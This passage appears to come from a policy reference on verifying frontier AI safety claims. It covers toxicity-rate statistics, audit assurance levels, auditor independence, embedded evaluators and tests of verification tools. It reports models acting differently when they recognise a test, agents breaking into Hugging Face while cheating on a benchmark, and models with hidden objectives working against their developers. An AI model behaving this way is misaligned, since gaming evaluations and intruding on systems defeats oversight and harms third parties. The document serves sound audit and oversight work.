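where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 12 toxic replies in 500, the interval runs from about 1.4% to 4.1%, so the true rate could easily be above the limit. The table shows how it narrows if the observed rate stays at 2.4%.

| Prompts | Toxic replies | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 | 1.4% to 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 1.6% to 3.5% |
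| 2,000 | 48 | 1.8% to 3.2% |
| 5,000 | 120 | 2.0% to 2.9% |

A regulator concerned only about the rate being too high can use a one-sided bound, which needs fewer prompts than a two-sided one. The simplest version is p + 1.645√(p(1 − p)/n). When the observed rate p is 2.4%, this bound falls to 3% once the number of prompts n reaches about 1,760. The one-sided Wilson bound is stricter and needs about 2,190. The law or its guidance should name the formula, because a provider with 48 toxic replies in 2,000 would meet a 3% limit under the first formula but not under the second.

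Even with 2,190 prompts, an honest provider's model would fail about half the time if its true rate were 2.4%, because roughly half of all samples would show a higher rate. The auditor would need about 6,300 prompts to give the model a 90% chance of passing the Wilson version.

The invented rule, which requires fewer than 30 toxic replies to 1,000 prompts, doesn't account for this uncertainty. A model with a true rate of 3.5% would pass about one time in six. The regulator could lower the limit to 21 toxic replies, which would give 95% confidence that a passing model was below 3%, but a model with a true rate of 2.4% would then fail about 70% of the time. With only 1,000 prompts, the regulator has to choose whether users or honest providers bear more of the risk, while a larger test would reduce the risk to both.

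Running 6,300 prompts on protected hardware takes little effort, but writing them takes a lot, so an auditor may write 50 prompts and make ten variations of each. If a model handles one variation badly, it will probably handle the others badly too, so 500 such prompts provide less information than 500 unrelated ones. With a correlation of 0.2 between variations of the same prompt, they would be equivalent to only about 179 independent prompts (500 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2)), and the Wilson interval for an observed rate of 2.4% would run from about 1.0% to 5.8%.

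The calculation also assumes that the auditor samples from the right population. Suppose a chatbot gives toxic replies to 1% of English prompts and 6% of Spanish ones, and 60% of its users write in Spanish. Its overall rate is 4%. An auditor who tested only in English would estimate about 1%, and testing more fresh English prompts would only increase confidence in that wrong figure. The rule should therefore specify whose use the sample has to represent, and the auditor needs current figures on who uses the service. Usage changes, so a sample that was representative at the audit may not be a year later.

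### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic treats this as only partly undermining its assessments of its models' alignment, a judgment that thezvi (2026) disputes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Verification can rule out a simpler explanation for a difference in behavior, that the provider swapped the model, and can confirm that the test used the prompts the auditor chose. It cannot show how the model would have replied if it had taken the test for an ordinary conversation, because a proof covers only the computation that took place.

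Auditors can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by drawing prompts from ordinary use. They could also have a protected machine score a random sample of real conversations, with users' consent, and release only the number of toxic replies. Suppose 2.4% of replies were toxic in the audit and 4% in ordinary use, with large samples and matching certificates. The regulator would then know that the audit had not represented ordinary use, but would still have to find out whether the model had recognized the test or the auditor had chosen easier prompts.

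## Why independent auditors are still needed

Regulators would need auditors even if proofs were perfect. Suppose a regulator could confirm, without trusting anyone, that the model on sale had given 24 toxic replies to 1,000 fresh prompts. Someone would still have to choose the prompts, interpret the result, and find out what else the company was doing.

### What no proof covers

The 3% rule needs a definition of "toxic" and a set of prompts, and whoever supplies them can strongly influence the result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and pass marks, and to widen an inquiry when they notice something odd. A proof covers only a statement that somebody fixed in advance, so if the auditor notices halfway through that the chatbot becomes abusive in long conversations, a person has to decide to change the test.

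Results also need interpretation, because 24 mild insults and 24 calls to violence could produce the same certificate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel says in the same report that results vary more as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together.

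Some of the risk comes from models that are not on sale. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Valid certificates for every product OpenAI sold would not have covered those agents. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". A company may have research models, special versions for large customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and an accurate audit of only the best-behaved one can mislead readers about the company.

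A technical audit can also miss poor security practice. A company may protect its public service well but store its model's weights carelessly, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters the auditor had checked. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

Company decisions are even harder to verify with a proof. An auditor may need to know whether managers followed their own rules for releasing a model, or whether the safety team could have stopped the launch. A digital signature can show that nobody altered an approval email, but the auditor would still have to ask the manager why they approved the release.

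### Frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits that cover all of this. They use "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors do both using deep, secure access to non-public information.

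The auditor examines the company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance. The audit covers deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and harms that emerge from how people use AI, such as emotional dependence. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that already assess AI companies, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, and would gain work if governments adopted the plan. They still openly acknowledge that a basic audit can establish little.

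The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) make those limits explicit.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Deception it could rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months with several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | None, though it can find glaring gaps |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, with samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Picking out favorable test results, but not sophisticated fraud |
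| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access to all models, with a right to examine any process and interview all relevant staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | That nobody has found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography or a completely new way to cheat | Deliberate deception by a determined, well-funded company, including fairly small hidden training runs |

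Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

An AAL-1 audit can reach a wrong conclusion even when the company is honest. Anthropic did not know that its filters were off on the platforms its contractors used, so an auditor who accepted its description of those filters would have repeated the mistake. An AAL-2 auditor might have found the fault, but only if the sample had included those platforms.

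### What the higher levels are waiting for

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and the main obstacle is completeness. An auditor can check the records a company hands over, but establishing that nothing is missing is much harder. An employee can disable a filter by changing one setting or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick.

One remedy is compute accounting, or tracking what all of a company's chips have been doing. Suppose the chips can perform 10^26 operations a month and the auditor can account for 97% of them. The missing 3% is 3 × 10^24 operations a month, enough to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in four months. An auditor would therefore need very precise accounts to rule out a secret training run.

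Proof of training would let auditors spot models of unknown origin by showing that a particular training run produced a particular model. But zkLLMPoT, the system for such proofs, has handled only models far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

Another obstacle is the conflict between disclosure and secrecy. In January, Brundage and colleagues were still waiting for protected hardware that could handle frontier models and for more efficient zero-knowledge proofs. The Gemini pilot and FlashProve have since made considerable progress on both, but neither can show that a company has disclosed all its models.

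The higher levels also require continuous monitoring, because one change can invalidate an audit within minutes. Brundage and colleagues suggest a data diode, a one-way link that lets a small, agreed amount of information leave a data center but lets no commands in. That information could show, for instance, that the machines were still running an audited model rather than training a new one. Brundage and colleagues also want independent teams to attack the monitoring tools before anyone relies on them.

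Of the four levels, AAL-4 uses the most cryptography and also needs the most auditors. The plan relies on people as well as machines, with rewards for whistleblowers, background checks on auditors and unannounced inspections. By one estimate, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments begin soon.

### Licensed private auditors

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued that the public knew about the hacking incidents of July 2026 only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have discovered them. A victim may notice a break-in and report it, but the argument holds for failures that never leave the company. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

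Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government sets the outcomes that AI systems must achieve, and licensed organizations compete to verify whether they do. Companies that opt in get a trusted label and more legal certainty. Under the 3% toxicity rule, legislators would choose the limit, and the licensed auditors would work out how best to measure toxicity. The auditors could pay higher salaries than a government and update their tests faster.

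In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl quotes Freedman's hope that this would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Scholl also describes a similar 2023 design by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which a developer's private regulator could impose meaningful penalties without losing the developer as a client. Scholl points out that Fathom's version lacks such penalties. An IVO that found a moderate fault would have to either overlook it or refuse certification and risk losing the client.

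California's SB 813 adopts part of the idea. Fathom's *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI* calls it the country's first comprehensive independent verification law, and Governor Newsom has ordered the state to carry it out sooner than planned. But because an audit under the law counts only as evidence in a lawsuit, companies have less reason to volunteer for one than Fathom's model assumes. It would be worse to give companies a generous legal shield in return for a shallow audit, because that would do more to protect them than to protect people. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could have this effect.

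### The credit rating precedent

Scholl's main objection is that companies would shop for lenient auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans together and paid government-certified credit rating agencies to grade the packages. If an analyst doubted that a package deserved the top AAA rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. A strict agency lost business immediately, while any penalty for a lenient one was about a decade away and too small to threaten its survival.

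Scholl also cites accounting firms as a precedent. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its accountants faced a fine of $745,000, less than Brundage and colleagues estimate one AAL-2 audit would cost. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after the collapse of Enron, an energy company it had audited. But Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain.

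How strict audits are then depends on what customers want. The buyer of a building wants a strict fire inspection because the buyer's own property could burn. Scholl expects some buyers of AI to prefer light checks and more features, since other people would bear much of the harm. Brundage and colleagues are more hopeful that insurers and large customers will reward rigor. But they acknowledge that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they want progress on other ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

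Limits on how much of its income an auditor can earn from one client are hard to apply in such a small industry. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. A firm that audited all six and had no other clients would earn at least 16.7% of its fees from one of them, exceeding both limits.

Assigning auditors at random would stop companies from shopping for lenient ones. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. That seems too pessimistic, because a public body could give more assignments to auditors who found faults that others had missed. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that could judge this, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. Even if random assignment slowed innovation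 somewhat, removing auditors' incentive to be lenient would justify it.

Verifiable evidence would not have prevented the rating failures, because the weakness was in the agencies' judgment, which the banks paid for. A cryptographic proof that an agency had used the correct loan data would have made a bad AAA rating look more credible.

### When a government should audit by itself

Governments can also do the audits themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in areas including aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It scores each industry on how uncertain and severe its risks are, how much it costs to verify claims, how sensitive the information is, and how far a few companies dominate the market.

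Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these scores were high. In nuclear cybersecurity, they judge the audits and help collect the evidence. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that governments take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public oversight could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security. The public body might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States.

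The study describes who audits each industry but does not measure how well the audits work. It assumes that a regime suited to its industry's risks is effective. Some of its measures are crude, such as counting Google News results to estimate public concern. Nine cases also can't show what caused the differences. The recommendation is still sensible for tests involving weapons or military secrets, where officials may already have the necessary clearances.

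Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and one institution could otherwise hold too much power over AI. They accept that AAL-4 would probably need government involvement. Public auditors can have conflicts of interest too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". An agency that answered to him might face pressure to agree.

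### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

The leading companies offered a voluntary alternative. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in the company and giving them a right to publish and access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary or security-sensitive material, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

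The White House accord followed on September 29, with a pledge to use an independent external auditor or evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define independence or specify who is qualified. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but the criticism is fair, since two companies could meet the pledge with audits of very different quality.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a standard Accenture does not appear to meet. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would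 use their own money but would still depend on Anthropic for access.

Control over publication was also in dispute. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its past evaluators had controlled their conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise of publication "without editorial control". OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

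On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

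The assessors can see some unreleased models, source code and training data, far more than most outside evaluators have had. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites a researcher who says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

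Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms break Altman's promise. That is right on the published terms, because an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues would not have ordinary employee access. The arrangement also falls well short of AAL-3.

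Evaluators also need time. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

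Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, tells Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. But he warns that auditors who stay long enough to have a desk and go to staff drinks may find it difficult to criticize their new friends. Large banks and nuclear plants in the United States accept resident inspectors, but they answer to a government regulator.

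Models may also respond differently to insiders. In August, Transluce reported that some models were more cautious when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. The effect was small on average, but an embedded evaluator should still run some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

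Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and had implied that he leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang warned that other employees would now be afraid to raise concerns.

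OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. It gave no details and said it generally kept employment matters private. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

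The public evidence does not settle who is right. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Six weeks later, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR but acknowledged that the assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who saw a colleague lose a job after working closely with an auditor might well say less to the next auditor.

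### What verifiable evidence would change

Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Verification tools help most with collecting evidence. Reuters reports that the companies were considering rules that would have staff watch embedded evaluators at work and bar the evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Protected hardware would remove part of the reason for such rules, but it would not help when an evaluator needed to read training code or interview an engineer.

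Commitments could make redactions easier to check. An auditor could publish a commitment to the full report before showing it to the company. A regulator with the right to read the full text could then confirm that it was the original and see what the company had removed. A transparency log that recorded every audit when it began would also expose a company that replaced a strict auditor with a lenient one. The regulator would still have to decide whether the redactions were justified and whether the company had a good reason to change auditors.

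In the dispute at OpenAI, tamper-evident records of file access could help show what the researchers had shared with METR, if an independent person could examine them. The records would not show why OpenAI acted as it did, and employees who knew the company was recording every exchange might become even more reluctant to talk to auditors.

Even with these tools, payment from the company or friendships with its staff could still influence auditors. The company could also still limit interviews to an approved list of people, and a signed transcript wouldn't change that. But tools could give a team with six days on site more time for interviews. At AAL-2, for example, auditors have to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, and protected hardware could do that automatically.

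## What a decision-maker needs to know about an auditing tool

An auditor who uses protected hardware to save time still has to persuade a regulator to believe the output. Premise 6 of the argument for verifiable audits is that decision-makers can tell a sound tool from an unsound one. Research on the tools auditors already use, most of which are much simpler, suggests that even professionals find this difficult.

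### The tools auditors already have

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools for auditing AI between August 2022 and September 2023. They counted anything an auditor might use, from software to checklists, and sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit. They also interviewed 35 people who audited AI or built audit tools, from 24 organizations including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms.

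| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems to audit and harms to look for | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Choose the principles or rules to audit against | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Get controlled access to a company's model or data | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the company's help | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure or explain what a system does | 116 |
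| Audit communication | Present the results to other people | 2 |
| Advocacy | Press for changes afterward | 13 |

The numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools belong to several stages. The study's summary table lists slightly higher numbers for six of the seven stages.

Auditors had many principles to audit against and many ways to measure a system, but very little help getting access to one. Most tools for verifiable audits would count as transparency infrastructure, and companies had built nine of the 12 tools in that group. Several interviewees distrusted access that a company controlled. Companies often left out details such as how they had sampled the data or which version of a model it came from. Some also required auditors to explain the purpose of a study before granting access, which could compromise the results.

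The interviewees had other needs that few tools met. They wanted standards that covered more than fairness, and better ways to involve the people an AI system affects. One government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what a data set's tables and columns meant, but Ojewale and colleagues found no tools designed to help auditors manage or process data. They also found no public registry of audit reports. Auditors who collected data without permission worried about breaking a platform's terms of service and, in the United States, possibly a federal hacking law.

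The study can't show how common these problems are, because the researchers recruited interviewees largely through their own contacts and searched mainly in English. It also ended before anyone had built the prototypes described in earlier sections. But if practitioners struggled to judge a fairness toolkit, officials are unlikely to find a cryptographic proof easier to judge.

### Whether recommended tools work

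Several interviewees doubted that popular tools for performance analysis were valid. The most popular one on the code-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. For example, it might attribute a refused loan mainly to the applicant's income. Ojewale and colleagues cite research by Kumar and co-authors, who argue that SHAP's values are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for judging whether a decision was fair or working out how someone could get it changed.

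Official guidance often suggests such tools anyway, according to work by Kaye and Dixon cited in the study. A regulator therefore can't treat another government's recommendation as evidence that a tool works. Berman and co-authors have called for more research on whether governance tools are effective, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest that policymakers could require peer review or official vetting of audit tools. Vetting would be easier if more developers published their code. About 30% of the performance analysis tools were proprietary, compared with 22% of all the tools.

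Financial auditing, a more established profession, has a similar problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a review of the six largest UK audit firms by their regulator, the Financial Reporting Council. None of the firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality, and five had no indicators for it. This was true despite the firms' trained staff, detailed standards and active regulator, so an AI auditor's good reputation is weak evidence that anyone has checked its software.

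Many AI audit methods are also too new to have a track record. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed methods for auditing AI systems made of several components. More than 66% were concepts or proposals, so an official who asks how such a method has performed will often find that nobody has used it. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be.

### What audit reports leave out

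An official could learn something about a tool from reports by auditors who have used it, if the reports described the test conditions. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports, published between 2023 and 2025, on leading AI models. They checked whether each report covered six things: who the evaluators were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company had chosen and paid them, and whether anyone had reviewed the work. They also looked for justifications, assumptions and limitations.

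Each item scored 0 if the report left it out, 1 for minimal coverage and 2 for full coverage. The average score was 0.86. Reports usually described what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but rarely the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) or the integrity of the process (0.15), which includes selection, payment and conflicts of interest. No report listed the changes to a model that would make the result out of date, known as obsolescence criteria.

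Thirteen of the 20 reports were developers' own papers or system cards. The other seven came from outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute, and all seven scored zero on integrity. Staufer and colleagues scored how much the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were, so a zero doesn't mean that an evaluator had a conflict of interest.

Of 21 governance frameworks examined, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, only eight required or recommended reporting on the integrity of an evaluation, and only two on the evaluators' access and resources. Evaluators had little official reason to include the missing information.

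The proposed remedy is an "audit card", a standard template for this information that could form part of an existing report. It would help, but ten experts the team interviewed said that policymakers are short of time and technical understanding, and often read evaluation reports only at a high level. Even a well-completed card won't help an official who reads only the summary, so the summary needs to include the most important limits.

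### How ready the tools are

Officials also need to know whether a tool exists outside the laboratory. In a September 2026 paper, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing deployed AI models on a four-point readiness scale. The paper describes the scale as identical to the one in the April hardware paper, but the definitions differ.

| Rating | Definition in April | Definition in September |
|---|---|---|
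| Currently deployable | A working prototype or production system exists | A major provider has the underlying technology in commercial use |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | The technology exists but needs integration or scaling up, in about 2 to 3 years |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but has no working prototype | Key components are missing, and will take about 5 to 10 years |
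| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | An academic concept with no production-stage version |

Ansari rates hardware attestation as near-term. Cloud companies already rent out protected machines, but according to documentation Ansari saved in May 2026, none of four major providers offered attestation through the interface customers use to query a model. Ansari attributes this to the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology. Google's August pilot with outside evaluators supports this explanation, since it tested a commercial model on hardware that was already available.

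Proofs of inference, the zero-knowledge proofs that a model produced a given output, are rated "requires R&D". Ansari explains that researchers had demonstrated them only on small models and that they needed far more computing than was commercially viable. Two months later, FlashProve produced proofs for a model with 400 billion weights. A working prototype is enough to raise the rating under the April definition, but the rating might not change under the September definition, because a limit of 1,024 tokens and the need for an integer version of the model could count as missing components. The forecast of 5 to 10 years now looks too long.

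Ansari counts reports of capability evaluations among 15 mechanisms that are currently deployable, but rates two versions of them differently. Providers can already publish a test result, but adding cryptographic evidence that the test took place still requires research. None of the providers signed its evaluation results. A regulator that read only the summary might order results with this evidence but receive them without it.

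Readiness also differs from resistance to attack, so Ansari rates each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles: the developer, the company deploying the model, the user, and someone who retrains it. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, Ansari rates hardware attestation as only partial. Cryptographic proofs rate as inadequate because no provider sells them, not because a state could forge one. An official choosing a tool for a treaty could therefore reject proofs, the stronger cryptography, because of a rating that measures availability.

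Some of these ratings are also hard to explain. Hardware attestation is rated adequate against a moderately capable person who retrains a model, but only partly effective against a less capable one. A defense that stops the stronger attacker should normally stop the weaker one too.

The ratings are mostly one person's judgment. A second engineer independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms for readiness. The two agreed on five, including hardware attestation and proofs, and were one point apart on the others. Cohen's kappa measures how far such agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

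κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreements, 5/7 or about 0.71. The expected share, pₑ, is what two people would get by assigning the same mix of ratings at random, 19/49 or about 0.39. Kappa is therefore about 0.53, which people usually call moderate agreement. A weighted version, which counts larger differences as more serious, gives 0.74, or substantial agreement. Ansari chose the weighted version in advance but reports both, and warns that agreement on one more mechanism would have raised the weighted figure to 0.87.

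The second engineer worked from descriptions that Ansari had written, so agreement shows that another expert would draw the same conclusion from those descriptions, but not that the descriptions were complete. Nobody independently checked the ratings against different adversaries. The scale is useful for deciding which tools to investigate first, but too coarse to justify approving or rejecting one.

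### Eight questions to ask about a tool

The following list is this reference's own synthesis of the evidence above and in earlier sections, not an official checklist.

1. What exactly does the tool prove?
2. Against whom does the proof hold?
3. Whom does the regulator still have to trust?
4. What access and expertise does it take to run the tool and check its output?
5. What does it cost, and who pays?
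6. What happens when the model changes?
7. How has the tool, or the technology behind it, failed?
8. Who has tested it independently?

A vendor should be able to say today, in one sentence, what its tool proves, naming the model, the test, the run and the result. "It proves that the chatbot is safe" is too vague. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that an audit needs a baseline fixed in advance, which may be a technical specification, a legal requirement or a voluntary ethical principle. A tool can directly check only a technical specification. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, machine-checkable evidence can show that a company has met a "precisely stated technical obligation". It can't replace evidence about the company's procedures and the people who run them.

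The third question also has a factual answer for any tool, because its designers know who makes the chip, who signs the attestation and who can change the software. A vendor that claims its tool requires no trust in anyone either doesn't understand the tool or is hiding something. The Gemini pilot's designers set a good example by disclosing that the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code.

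*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) offers a useful way to answer the fourth question, which is to compare the level of access that the required evidence depends on with the level an independent verifier can actually get. If the verifier's level is at least as high, the verifier can do the job. If it is lower, there is an "audit gap", which a controlled form of access may or may not close. For example, if a law requires evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, and producing that evidence takes white-box access, an auditor who can only send prompts has an audit gap, however good the software is.

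Vendors can quote a price for running a tool, but people disagree about who should pay the auditor. The sixth question is also only partly settled. An old certificate clearly no longer matches a changed model, but there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit. None of the 20 reports includes criteria for when an evaluation becomes obsolete, which suggests that evaluators rarely address the matter.

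The other three questions have no agreed answers. Ansari's list of 12 kinds of adversary is one attempt to define whom a tool must withstand, but two vendors can both promise protection against a "sophisticated attacker" and mean very different things. A new tool may have no known failures only because few people have tried to break it. A vendor can name its testers, but regulators have no common rule for how much testing is enough.

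More openness about failures would help most. Ansari suggests copying aviation, where investigators are separate from both the airlines and the regulator, and reports of safety problems aren't used to establish liability. Vendors will disclose fewer flaws if they expect to be sued each time they disclose one.

A regulator should reject any tool whose vendor can't answer the first question. Weak answers to the other questions are a reason to limit the tool's use, for example by accepting it for a domestic audit but not for a treaty.

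### The questions applied to the 3% rule

Suppose a vendor offers a tool for checking the 3% rule. It runs 6,300 fresh prompts through a chatbot on protected hardware and produces a signed record showing that 151 replies (2.4%) were toxic. If the prompts represent ordinary use, the sample is large enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3%.

The record proves that a system with a particular hash gave 151 replies that a particular scoring program classified as toxic. The regulator needs to check whether the hash covers the filter and the system prompt as well as the weights. The regulator also needs evidence from outside the tool that the scoring program can detect abuse.

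The protection should be good enough against a company that faces a fine, provided the machine is in a building the company doesn't control. The regulator still has to trust the chip maker, the building's guards and the auditor who chose the prompts. Checking the signature takes seconds and no special skill, but someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the approved hash.

Writing good prompts will be a large part of the cost, far more than computing. When the provider updates the chatbot, it can register the new hash and run the test again. Researchers have broken several kinds of protected hardware, so the vendor should explain which attacks apply to its chips and how it would withdraw a faulty chip. It should also name an outside team that has attacked this version of the tool and hand over that team's full findings.

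The regulator can learn more by testing the tool with planted faults. It could arrange five trials on a small open-weight model:

1. An honest run.
2. A run in which the provider loads a different model after committing to the first.
3. A run that uses an old scoring program.
4. A run that stops after 5,000 prompts and counts the rest as harmless.
5. An honest run, after which someone changes the result from 210 toxic replies to 151.

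A sound tool should accept the first and reject the other four. The trials would take a few days and require little knowledge of cryptography. The fifth would catch a vendor that had copied the Attestable Audits pseudocode without adding the missing signature on the result.

Planted faults test a tool only against the kinds of cheating that the regulator thinks of. They can't show whether a skilled attacker could read the chip's memory or forge a proof, and an official can't judge that from a demonstration. Premise 6 is therefore plausible for crude tools, such as a signature on a file of weights that a vendor sells as a "verified audit". Officials will have to rely on specialists to find a subtle flaw in a carefully built tool.

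### A signed report, an attestation and a proof

Suppose three providers each claim that their chatbot meets the 3% rule, and each submits a genuine document as evidence. The first submits a report signed by an auditor, the second an attestation from protected hardware, and the third a zero-knowledge proof.

| | Signed auditor's report | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
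| What the regulator can conclude | A named auditor claims that the chatbot passed | A genuine chip loaded the approved software, which tested the identified system and recorded the result | The committed model meets the limit on the prompts used |
| What could still be wrong | The auditor made a mistake or lied, or the provider deceived the auditor | Someone broke the chip, or the approved software has a fault | Customers use a different version, or the checking software has a fault |
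| What a failed check means | Someone forged or altered the report | The hardware, software or record is not the approved one | The proof is invalid, but the model may or may not meet the limit |
| Can it cover the company's conduct? | Yes | No | No |
| Best use | A new product, or a suspected problem | Repeated tests with secret prompts | Spot checks when the provider controls the machine |

The entries for the attestation and the proof assume that the designers have linked every part correctly and that the provider committed to its model before seeing any prompts.

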